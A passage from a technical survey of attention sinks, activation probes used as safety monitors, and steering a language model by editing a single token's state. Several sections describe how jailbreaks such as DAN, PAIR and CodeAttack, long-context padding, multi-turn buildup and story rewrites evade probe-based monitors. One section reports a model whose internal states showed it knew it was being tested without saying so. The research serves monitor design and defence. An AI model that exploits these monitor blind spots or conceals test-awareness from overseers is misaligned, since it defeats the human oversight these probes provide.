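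Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers let a token attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the text sink. A few image tokens take its place, but their values are of normal size and make up most of what attention adds in those layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model reads them. By the standard of Fesser and colleagues, they could still be broadcast sinks that add the same vector for every picture. Swapping in values from another image would test this.

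### Designs that remove the need for a sink

Developers have two main ways to let a head do nothing without a sink. Gated attention multiplies the head's output by numbers between zero and one that depend on the current token:

$$o_i' = \sigma(W x_i) \odot o_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the layer's input at that position, $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from zero to one, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A gate near zero switches the head off, wherever its attention goes. Rizwan and colleagues summarise the main result, from Qiu and colleagues in 2025. In a model with 15 billion parameters, gating cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A version that used one gate for all heads only cut it to 30.1%, presumably because heads need to switch off at different times.

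The other approach adds a term to the softmax that belongs to no token. With $s_{ij}$ for the score before the softmax and $b$ for a number that each head learns,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})} .$$

If all the scores are well below $b$, the attention weights add up to almost zero. Sok and colleagues note that Miller proposed a fixed constant in the denominator in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a learned one.

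Developers have tried both approaches in large models, with mixed results. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gating in the 24 of its 93 layers that attend to the whole context. The other layers use a different mechanism with a fixed-size memory. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Rizwan's team also failed to reproduce the published effect of gating in its own tiny models. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a trial of the learned softmax term. The term absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the developers left the term out of their final design.

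Gating seems to weaken sinks more than it moves them. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that an inserted end-of-sequence token was still the strongest sink in 71% to 99% of evaluations of gated models, though it drew 2.8 to 5.4 times less attention. A high attention share is probably better evidence that a token holds information when the model is gated, but it still isn't enough, especially since gating made broadcast sinks more common in one vision transformer.

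### Telling a sink from a carrier

The following checks go from cheap to expensive.

1. Check whether the token can attend to the segment at all. If it comes before the segment in a causal model, it can't hold anything about it.
2. In each head where the token draws a lot of attention, compare the length of its value with the average for other tokens. The cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5 are a reasonable start. A token can be null in one head and active in another. A tiny value also doesn't prove that the residual stream is empty, only that this head takes almost nothing from it.
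3. Hold the attention weights fixed and set the value to zero. Then replace it with the same token's value from an input with different content.
4. Check whether the output moves towards the other input's content, since an arbitrary value can change it just as much.

| Test | Null sink | Broadcast sink with a constant value | Information carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of value | Near zero | Ordinary | Ordinary |
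| Set value to zero | Little change | Large change | Large change, unless other routes make up for it |
| Use value from another input | Little change | Little change | Output moves towards the other input |
| Block attention to the token | Can be a large change | Large change | Large change, unless other routes make up for it |

Chameleon's end-of-image token behaves like a carrier, because copying its state from another picture changes the model's answer.

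## How much can a monitor see at one token?

A probe at one token can often detect whether a short request is harmful, or whether the model is about to refuse it. These two properties are easiest to detect at different tokens, so a monitor that reads the wrong token can miss attacks. In Google DeepMind's tests on long inputs, the most successful probes combined information from many tokens.

### Training a probe at one position

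The simplest probe is linear. It takes the residual stream $h_D^l$ at a chosen position $D$ and layer $l$, and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_D^l + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the input has some property, such as being harmful, $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $b$ is a learned number. To train the probe, developers run labelled examples through the model, save the state at $D$ for each one, and choose $w$ and $b$ to minimise

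$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right] ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The language model itself stays the same. In use, the monitor computes $p$ from a state that the model has produced anyway, and raises an alarm if $p$ exceeds a threshold.

A simpler method sets $w$ to the average state for examples with the property minus the average state for examples without it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) needed only ten pairs of texts to build a probe this way that detects breaches of written regulations.

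A probe will pick up anything that distinguishes its two groups of training examples, so the examples need to be chosen carefully. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained a deception probe on 306 true facts. Each fact appeared once after a system prompt describing an honest assistant and once after one describing a deceptive assistant. They cut the last five words of each fact, so that the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely, and let the probe read only the remaining words. These were identical in both versions, so any difference in the model's states at those words must have come from the system prompt through attention. Even so, the probe could be detecting the instruction to deceive rather than an intention to deceive.

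Developers also have to choose which layer to monitor. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, repeatedly training a probe on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined. They used layer 31, which had performed best in an earlier run.

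A prompt has only one last token, but a document may contain hundreds of full stops. A monitor that reads all of them needs a rule for combining their scores, which makes it a pooled monitor that skips most tokens. Developers also cannot assume that a probe trained at one position will work at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes an experiment that fitted a direction at the last token, used it to score every token and kept the highest score. This did worse than scoring the last token alone.

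### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

In a chat prompt, special tokens after the user's instruction mark the end of the user's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. Both tokens can attend to the entire instruction, so they could in principle hold the same information.

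At each position, Zhao and colleagues located two clusters of states, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. The clusters differ in both harmfulness and the model's response, so comparing them can't establish which of the two a position encodes, but examining the model's mistakes can help. Harmful instructions that the model accepted lay closer to the other harmful instructions at the last instruction token, but closer to the other accepted ones at the last prompt token. Harmless instructions that the model refused likewise switched from the harmless cluster to the refused one.

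Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions and found the pattern expected for harmfulness only at the last instruction token. They had chosen these positions because removing the tokens after the instruction made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

Another experiment supports the claim that the two signals differ in meaning. Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

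This matters for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong, so a probe for refusal at the last prompt token would miss them. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor that classifies an instruction by the cluster it falls into at the last instruction token. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, the monitor was right 75% of the time on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

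The best position for reading harmfulness was therefore the end of the user's own text, usually a word or punctuation mark, rather than the special token that follows. The last prompt token has to determine how the reply begins, so it makes sense that refusal dominates there. But the clusters show only the largest differences between states, so a probe trained to separate harmfulness from refusal, with the model's mistakes among its examples, might still find harmfulness at the last prompt token.

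### Attacks that the prompt tokens miss

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, though how much they differ depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and differ most in the late layers, so a harmfulness probe in the middle of that model may partly measure refusal.

They then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27. The prompt columns below refer to the two positions that Zhao and colleagues used.

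| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | Present | Weak | Strong |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Weak | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

A harmfulness probe at the last instruction token would catch only the first attack. A second probe, for refusal at the last prompt token, might also catch PAIR, but CodeAttack looked much like a harmless prompt at both positions. The harmfulness signal reappeared once the model began writing the harmful reply.

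Chua and colleagues derived the reply directions from the average state over the first 32 tokens of a reply. But they compared the attacks by measuring each kind at the reply token where its signals peaked. In real use, nobody knows that token in advance, so a monitor would probably detect weaker signals. It would also have to hold back the start of the reply, or the user might read harmful text before the alarm.

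*Persona Vectors* (2025) predicts traits of a reply from the last prompt token, before the model writes the reply. But these predictions may depend on which character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts directions for the same traits under several personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and so did how well probes worked. A probe from the default assistant may therefore be least reliable when a prompt has pushed the model out of its usual role.

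Further training can also move these signals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that training small models to imitate larger ones in a chat format shifted the refusal direction.

### One token or many?

A pooled probe combines information from all the tokens in a text. With $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for their states at one layer, three common probes compute these scores before the final $\sigma$:

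$$f_{\text{last}} = w \cdot h_n , \qquad f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j , \qquad f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}\,(v \cdot h_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}} .$$

The attention probe learns a vector $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a vector $v$, which determines what each token contributes to the score.

McKenzie and colleagues compared these designs on high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They trained the probes on synthetic examples and tested them on six quite different datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The attention and mean probes were among the best, while the last-token probe "consistently performs poorly". McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires context from throughout the conversation.

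But the last token can attend to every part of the conversation, so if that explanation is right, the model must not have gathered the relevant context there in a form a linear probe could use. The choice of layer may also have put the last-token probe at a disadvantage. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 for every design, and the published comparison of layers used a mean probe. The last token might hold a better summary in a later layer, after more rounds of attention.

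Sadhu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on regulatory cases of under 512 tokens. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Their probe reached 0.952 at the last token, 0.885 when they took the maximum over all tokens, and 0.853 when they averaged over them. So one position can hold a very good summary of a short text.

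It is less clear what the summary contained. The probe was just as accurate when the rule was deleted from the text or replaced with a different one. A classifier given only which words a case contained, without the rule, reached 0.896. The last token probably held a general signal of wrongdoing, which isn't enough to check compliance with a particular rule. Sadhu and colleagues found the same weakness in separate guard models that read the whole text, so reading a single token isn't the cause.

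In other comparisons, no one method was always best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes probes for environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics, which were the easiest to detect, while taking the maximum over tokens worked best for the other two. Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data.

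Reading only one token saves very little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a mean probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8,000 operations per token, while running the model needs about 140 billion. A developer who already runs the model can therefore probe every token with little extra computation. Storing the states is a larger burden, mainly during training.

### Why long inputs favour pooling

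In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Input length made the biggest difference in their tests. Their work informed the monitors Google now runs on Gemini.

The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long ones, Kramár and colleagues put a harmful request at the start of a body of software code, at the end, or just before the last block. Harmless long prompts made in much the same way averaged over 900,000 tokens. All the probes below were trained on short prompts, except the one marked in the table as trained on long prompts.

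| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention within a moving window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention-trained, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |

The mean probe missed almost every long attack because averaging dilutes the signal. If $m$ harmful tokens in a prompt of $n$ tokens each score $s$ higher than harmless tokens would, the average rises by $ms/n$. A harmful request of 90 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 therefore raises the average by $s/10{,}000$.

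An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but its softmax has the same weakness at this length. Suppose each of the 90 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. Together they still receive only

$$\frac{90 \times 1{,}000}{90 \times 1{,}000 + 899{,}910} \approx 9\%$$

of the total. The probe would have to learn a much sharper contrast, and short prompts give it little reason to.

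Taking the highest score avoids dilution but creates more chances for a false alarm. If each token of a harmless prompt has a probability $q$ of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the whole prompt triggers an alarm with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

If each token in a harmless prompt independently has a one-in-a-million chance $q$ of causing a false alarm, a 900,000-token prompt has about a 59% chance of at least one. Real tokens aren't independent, but this explains why a probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

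The moving window computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so distant code can't dilute a harmful request's effect on the score and one odd token can't easily trigger an alarm. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the saved states no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

Kramár and colleagues' main results don't include a last-token probe, so they don't show how well a single position would have worked. A last-token probe in effect relies on the model's own attention to find the harmful passage and copy the relevant information to the end, instead of averaging over the code or taking a maximum over thousands of scores. The model should be more likely to copy this information for a request it is about to answer than for a dangerous passage that the reply doesn't use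 or that becomes relevant only several turns later. A pooled probe can still detect such a passage from the passage's own tokens.

Pooling doesn't reliably catch deliberate attacks, either. The moving-window probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The mean probe missed 63% and 48%, respectively.

### A cap on recall

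No probe can detect information that never reaches its token. Suppose the token holds usable information about a share $c$ of the bad cases, and the probe detects a share $r$ of those. In the other bad cases, the token's state looks like that of a harmless one, so the probe raises an alarm only at its false positive rate $f$. Its recall, the share of all bad cases it catches, is then

$$R = c\,r + (1-c)\,f .$$

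If $c$ is 0.80 and $r$ is 0.95, the first term is $0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$. With a false positive rate of 1%, alarms raised by chance add only 0.002. So a probe that catches 95% of bad cases where the information is present catches about 76% of all bad cases, and even a perfect probe would catch only about 80%.

More training data can increase $r$ but not $c$. Reading a second token can increase $c$. If that token holds the information in half of the remaining cases, $c$ rises to 0.90 and recall to about 0.86. For example, some of the attacks that Chua and colleagues studied left little trace of harm at the last instruction token but a clear one in the reply.

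Developers could estimate the gap by training one probe on the single token and another on all tokens, then counting the bad cases that only the second catches. The count would be a minimum, because both probes could miss the same cases, and it would hold only for the kinds of cases in the test. An attacker who learns which prompts leave no trace at the token can send only those, which pushes $c$ towards zero.

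At Chameleon's end-of-image token, $c$ would probably be higher for a picture's main subject than for its fine details, but this is a guess based on interpretability experiments. McKenzie, Kramár and Zhao and their colleagues tested monitors only on text, not at an end-of-image token.

### False alarms when bad cases are rare

Even a probe with high recall can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are bad, and a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It correctly flags 95 conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

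$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\% .$$

A reviewer would need to read about 106 flagged conversations to find one bad one. If only 80% of the bad cases leave information at the token, true alarms fall to 76 and the number of false alarms stays the same. For half of the alarms to be correct at 95% recall, the false positive rate would need to fall to about one in 10,500.

A 1% false positive rate is realistic, since the moving-window probe in Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 1.23% of long ones. But 95% recall at that rate is optimistic for many tasks. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, and the best language model they tested as a monitor caught 55%.

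The false positive rate can also change greatly on new kinds of text. When Sadhu and colleagues used one fixed threshold across domains, the false positive rate at 95% recall rose to between 77% and 94%, which means a monitor would flag most harmless conversations. They recommend setting a new threshold for each domain, which requires labelled examples from that domain.

These numbers make a single-token probe unsuitable for blocking users automatically, but it could still be a useful first filter. In the example, it reduces a million conversations to about 10,000, which a slower and more accurate classifier could then check. If the second classifier kept 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 500 false ones would remain. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both misclassify the same harmless cybersecurity questions, the second will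 remove fewer false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues tested a similar arrangement that sends a case to a language model only when the probe's score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. The probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. A second classifier can't recover a bad case that the probe confidently marked as harmless, so the cap on recall still applies to any case that can't be detected from the token.

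### Turning a token's state into text

A probe outputs a number for a property chosen in advance, so it can't reveal an unexpected problem or explain an alarm. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes a state in words instead. It uses two copies of the language model. One learns to turn a state into a text description, and the other to rebuild the state from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the higher the reward for both.

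Their team at Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method revealed cases in which the model's states indicated that it was being tested, although it had written nothing about this. A developer could train a probe for this property, but only after thinking to look for it.

The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward them for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A description also covers only the state it starts from, so even a correct one will omit any fact missing from that state.

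In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that tools of this kind, which translate activations into text, were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. One reason to use them is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text gets less information. But Lindsey cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

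## Can editing one token filter or steer a model's behaviour?

Editing one token can steer some models, but nobody has yet shown that it can reliably filter what a model receives. In Chameleon, swapping the state of the end-of-image token usually changes which animal the model names. In some reasoning models, a learned token at the start of the reasoning greatly increases refusals of harmful requests. A filter has to remove one chosen piece of information without changing the rest, and neither edit does this.

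Researchers have made several kinds of edit to the state $h_D$ at a token D, and they are easy to confuse.

| Edit | New state | Result if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | $h'_D$, copied from another input | The model acts on the other input |
| Filtering | $h_D - (u \cdot h_D)\,u$ | The model loses one attribute and keeps everything else |
| Setting a mode | $h_D + \alpha v$ | Every input gets the same push, for example towards refusal |

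Here $u$ is a unit vector representing the attribute, $v$ is a direction representing a behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The filtering formula is the simplest version and assumes that the attribute lies along a single direction. Replacement and filtering act on information passing from a segment to later tokens, while setting a mode adds a signal that didn't come from the segment.

### Swapping one picture for another

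Serra and colleagues ran the clearest replacement experiment. They chose 20 kinds of animal from ImageNet, with 100 images of each, and arranged them in 10 pairs. In each pair, one animal was the base and the other was the target.

1. Run the model on a target image followed by "This animal is a", and save the state at the end-of-image token at every layer.
2. Run it on a base image with the same words. At one chosen layer, overwrite the end-of-image state with the saved state from that layer.
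3. Let the model finish, and record the probability it gives to each possible next word.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

Chameleon-34B refused to complete the original sentence, so they gave it an extra instruction to answer briefly.

They then compared the patched run with the ordinary run on the target image. With $q_i$ and $p_i$ for the probabilities that these two runs give to word $i$, the score is

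$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i) .$$

Subtracting the score from one gives the share of probability that would have to move to make the two runs identical. The score peaked at 0.86 in both Chameleon models and 0.70 in Emu3, so even at the best layer, 14% of the probability in Chameleon and 30% in Emu3 would still have to move.

After the swap, the target animal's name was more probable than the base animal's in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. This measure compares only the two names, so a case counts as a success even if the model's top choice is a third word. In LLaVA, the swap had no measurable effect.

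The Emu3 result shows why steering and filtering need separate tests. The knockout results showed that Emu3 can mostly do without this token when naming an animal. Yet when the token conflicts with the rest of the image, Emu3's answer usually follows the token.

The experiment doesn't show the "fine-grained" control that Serra and colleagues describe. They picked the animals to be different from one another, with pairs such as an alligator and a camel, or a penguin and a fox. The closest pair is probably a flamingo and an owl. They also copied the whole state, including whatever the token holds about the background, the number of animals and so on. An overseer who wanted to hide a face but keep the rest of a photograph would need a much more selective edit.

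The experiment also covered only the next word. In a longer description, the text can still attend to the original image tokens, which carry some detail in Chameleon. The model might therefore name a camel and then describe the swamp from the original alligator image. No one checked for side effects, such as worse answers to questions unrelated to the animal.

Copying a state from a single input may be less effective than using a steering vector. Ma and Rui also tried steering vectors like those of Maar and colleagues on the newline in Gemma-3-27B, with 100 prompts for each rhyme scheme. Steering in layers 30 to 40 changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases, compared with at most 67% for patching. Averaging over prompts removes much of what is specific to any one prompt, and multiplying the difference between the averages by 1.5 makes the edit stronger than a typical natural difference. In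 Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same method still had no effect at the newline, so a stronger edit doesn't help if the model doesn't use the token.

### What a filter would need

An edit at D would have to pass at least three tests to count as a filter. The model must no longer be able to give the removed attribute, however the user asks for it. It must still answer other questions about the same input, and it must behave normally on inputs that never had the attribute. Replacement experiments test none of these, because they measure whether new content arrives, not whether old content is gone.

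The main subject of a picture in Chameleon-7B is probably the best candidate for a real filter. Blocking the end-of-image token reduced the animal score to chance, so it seems that little of that information bypasses the token. Researchers could look for the directions that separate kinds of animal, delete them at that token, and then ask the model about the animal, the background and the colours. Finer details would be worse candidates because some of them bypass the token.

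Deleting the sentiment direction from Pythia's activations at commas is the closest thing to a filter in text, but the model still classified most reviews correctly.

In the rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made a more selective edit, changing only certain features at the newline. But the main result is how often lines ended in the injected word, which measures how well the edit inserted the new word. The old word could still have been available to the model for other purposes.

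The timing of an edit also matters, because a late edit can't change what later tokens have already read, and the model can undo an early one. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that could help. During generation, a model caches the keys and values of past tokens to avoid recomputing them. Once the model has processed the prompt, the method changes the cached keys and values at one token position, at every layer. Later tokens then attend to the changed version, and the edited token can't attend to the segment again.

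That method is meant for steering. A filter would have to make the change earlier, right after the model has processed D and before it processes the question, because otherwise the question's tokens would already have copied the original content. Even then, the segment's own tokens would still be in the cache, so the original content could still reach later tokens by other routes.

### Stronger delimiters between images

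Lee and colleagues come closer to filtering. Vision-language models often mix up images when a prompt contains several. In one example with two images, Qwen2.5-VL reported a man riding a bicycle in both, though he was only in the second. The model already had delimiters around each image, so ordinary delimiters don't stop this kind of leakage.

Their method multiplies the states of the delimiters by a constant at a few chosen layers. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of delimiter positions,

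$$h_t^{l} \rightarrow \lambda\, h_t^{l} \quad \text{for } t \in \mathcal{D}, \qquad \lambda > 1 .$$

To see what this does, we can split the attention output at an image token $i$ into two parts:

$$o_i = \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} A_{id}\, v_d + \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{D}} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The first sum is the "image tag", the shared vector that marks an image's tokens as belonging together. For tokens in the third image of a prompt, the third delimiter contributed about 15 times as much as the second and 30 times as much as the first.

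An image's tokens can attend only to a delimiter that comes before the image, so the tag labels the image rather than summarising it. In attention-sink terms, the delimiter works like a broadcast sink for one image's tokens.

Scaling a delimiter increases both the attention it receives and the size of the vector it adds. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scaling cut attention from the third image to the first two by about half. Attention within the third image stayed about the same, and attention from the text to the images fell by 10%.

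The softmax alone can't explain why the effect is so selective. Suppose an image token gives 40% of its attention to its delimiter, 40% to its own image and 20% to other images. If scaling triples the delimiter's weight before the shares are rescaled to sum to one, the new shares are 67%, 22% and 11%. Attention to the token's own image and attention to other images both fall by 44%. Lee and colleagues attribute the selectivity to the stronger tag, which may help tokens of the same image attend to one another in later layers. Differences between attention heads could also contribute.

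The table shows accuracy before and after scaling for five of the nine models in their main comparison, including every case where accuracy fell.

| Model | Mantis | MuirBench | MIRB | Q-Bench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.91 → 63.13 | 37.31 → 42.42 | 56.45 → 57.38 | 62.70 → 63.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.66 → 69.12 | 45.23 → 48.15 | 63.57 → 63.05 | 75.80 → 76.50 |
| InternVL3-1B | 47.00 → 49.77 | 28.62 → 29.38 | 38.49 → 40.25 | 50.80 → 50.20 |
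| InternVL3-2B | 52.07 → 54.38 | 27.69 → 27.65 | 44.38 → 46.96 | 65.20 → 65.60 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.21 → 64.06 | 35.04 → 35.35 | 47.88 → 48.19 | 73.90 → 74.20 |

Across nine models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose in 33 cases and fell in three. In 22 of the 33, it rose by less than one point. The method also improved accuracy by less than one point on prompts with several documents or tables, but Lee and colleagues chose the scaling settings for those prompts on the test set, so the gains may only reflect settings that happened to suit it.

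The choice of token and layer matters a good deal. On Mantis, scaling the delimiters of Qwen2.5-VL-3B in layers 0 to 3 gave the 63.13 in the table. Scaling them in layers 10 to 13 changed nothing, and scaling them in layers 22 to 25 cut accuracy to 54.84, close to the 53.46 that resulted from removing them altogether. (Lee and colleagues describe the drop from removal as about 10 percentage points, but it is 6.5 points by their figures, or 11% of the score.) Scaling the prompt's first token instead of the delimiters raised accuracy only to 60.37.

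Delimiter scaling weakens the flow of information from one image to another, but it weakens everything in that flow equally and can't pick out one attribute. It also leaves half of the attention between images in place, and a vector at half strength can still carry readable information. Content from two images can also mix in the text tokens, which still attend to every image. These limits are acceptable in a method meant to improve answers, but they would make it a poor defence against an attacker who hides instructions in one image to change how the model describes another. Lee and colleagues did not test it against such attacks.

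### A safety token at the start of reasoning

The strongest protective result from a single position concerns refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied reasoning models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and compared them with ordinary chat models from the same families. At each token they measured how far the states pointed in the direction of refusal, averaged over the $L$ layers:

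$$S_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l} h_t^l \cdot v_l ,$$

where $v_l$ is the refusal direction at layer $l$. On harmful requests, the two kinds of model looked fairly similar while they processed the prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's score stayed high and the reasoning model's dropped sharply. The reasoning models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. One of them showed a similar drop on harmless requests, so the drop isn't specific to danger.

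Forcing the 8-billion-parameter R1-8B to begin with the word "Safety" cut its rate of unsafe answers on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, from 37.4% to 4.5%. The same edit cut the rate from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter R1-7B. The full phrase "Let's think about safety first." reduced the rate slightly less than the single word did in both models. Adding the refusal direction at only the first generated token, without editing the words, lowered the rate to 7.4% for R1-8B and 15.0% for R1-7B.

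Yang and colleagues then replaced the word with a learned token called SafeToken. They trained only the new token's embedding, which is 4,096 numbers in R1-8B, on 1,000 examples. At run time, the token goes at the end of the prompt, where the reasoning begins. They also trained a separate token for the front of the prompt, using the same data and settings. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on two sets of harmful requests.

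| Model | Token | StrongReject | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | None | 37.3 | 35.0 |
| R1-8B | Front of prompt | 41.9 | 37.9 |
| R1-8B | Start of reasoning | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| R1-7B | None | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| R1-7B | Front of prompt | 64.9 | 56.4 |
| R1-7B | Start of reasoning | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Placing the token at the front of the prompt was worse than not using it. Different training settings might have suited that position better, but the gap is very large. Unlike a token at the end, a token at the front also can't attend to the request.

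As safety improved, the models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, R1-8B's over-refusal score rose from 5.2 to 11.6, and R1-7B's rose from 13.2 to 37.2. R1-8B's score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.9 to 66.0. Its score on the AIME mathematics contest fell from 40.0 to 26.7, while R1-7B's rose from 46.7 to 53.3. The contest has only 30 problems, so these are changes of four problems and two, which are weak evidence of any effect.

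SafeToken sets a general mode of behaviour and removes nothing from the request, which every later token can still attend to in full. Its embedding is the same for every request, but its state in later layers varies because it can attend to the request. This variation is probably why the model still answers most harmless questions.

SafeToken is weakest against GCG, an attack that adds specially optimised text to the request. It reduced R1-8B's unsafe answers from 62.0% to 25.3%, while retraining the whole model with a method called STAR-1 reduced them to 3.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that strong jailbreaks disturb the model's recognition of harm, while SafeToken only helps the model turn that recognition into a refusal. This explanation is plausible because other work has found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal.

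### One token or every token?

Most steering methods add a direction at every generated token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compared this with steering only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four. The experiments used four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, changing sentiment, changing politeness, and writing the final answer to a mathematics problem either in a box or as plain text.

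Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Full steering gave stronger control in some cases, and steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one. Ordinary prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, so editing the model's states isn't always worthwhile. Steering worked better than prompting for safety and for plain-text answers, where boxing the answer seems to be a default that instructions don't easily override.

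A single edit may need to be stronger to match many weak ones. Suppose full steering adds $\lambda v$ at every position in a set $S$, and the alternative adds $\beta v$ at one position $j$ in that set. If the attention weights stay fixed, a later token receives the same total push from both when

$$\beta = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j} ,$$

where $a_i$ is the later token's attention to position $i$. For 128 positions with equal attention and $\lambda = 0.1$, the single edit needs a strength of 12.8. If position $j$ gets ten times as much attention as each of the others, it needs only about 1.4. A token that attracts a lot of attention is therefore a cheap place to steer, provided the edit doesn't drive that attention away. Zhu and Zhu found that this formula gave the closest match in attention output among the strengths they tried, though the closest match isn't necessarily the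 best setting for behaviour.

Other experiments also used much larger steering strengths at a single token. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the maximum strength for a Gemma model was 50 at the last prompt token and 3 when steering all tokens. For a LLaMA model, the maximums were 80 and 3. The number of edited positions can't fully explain this difference, because the maximums for steering all output tokens were also 50 for Gemma and 80 for LLaMA.

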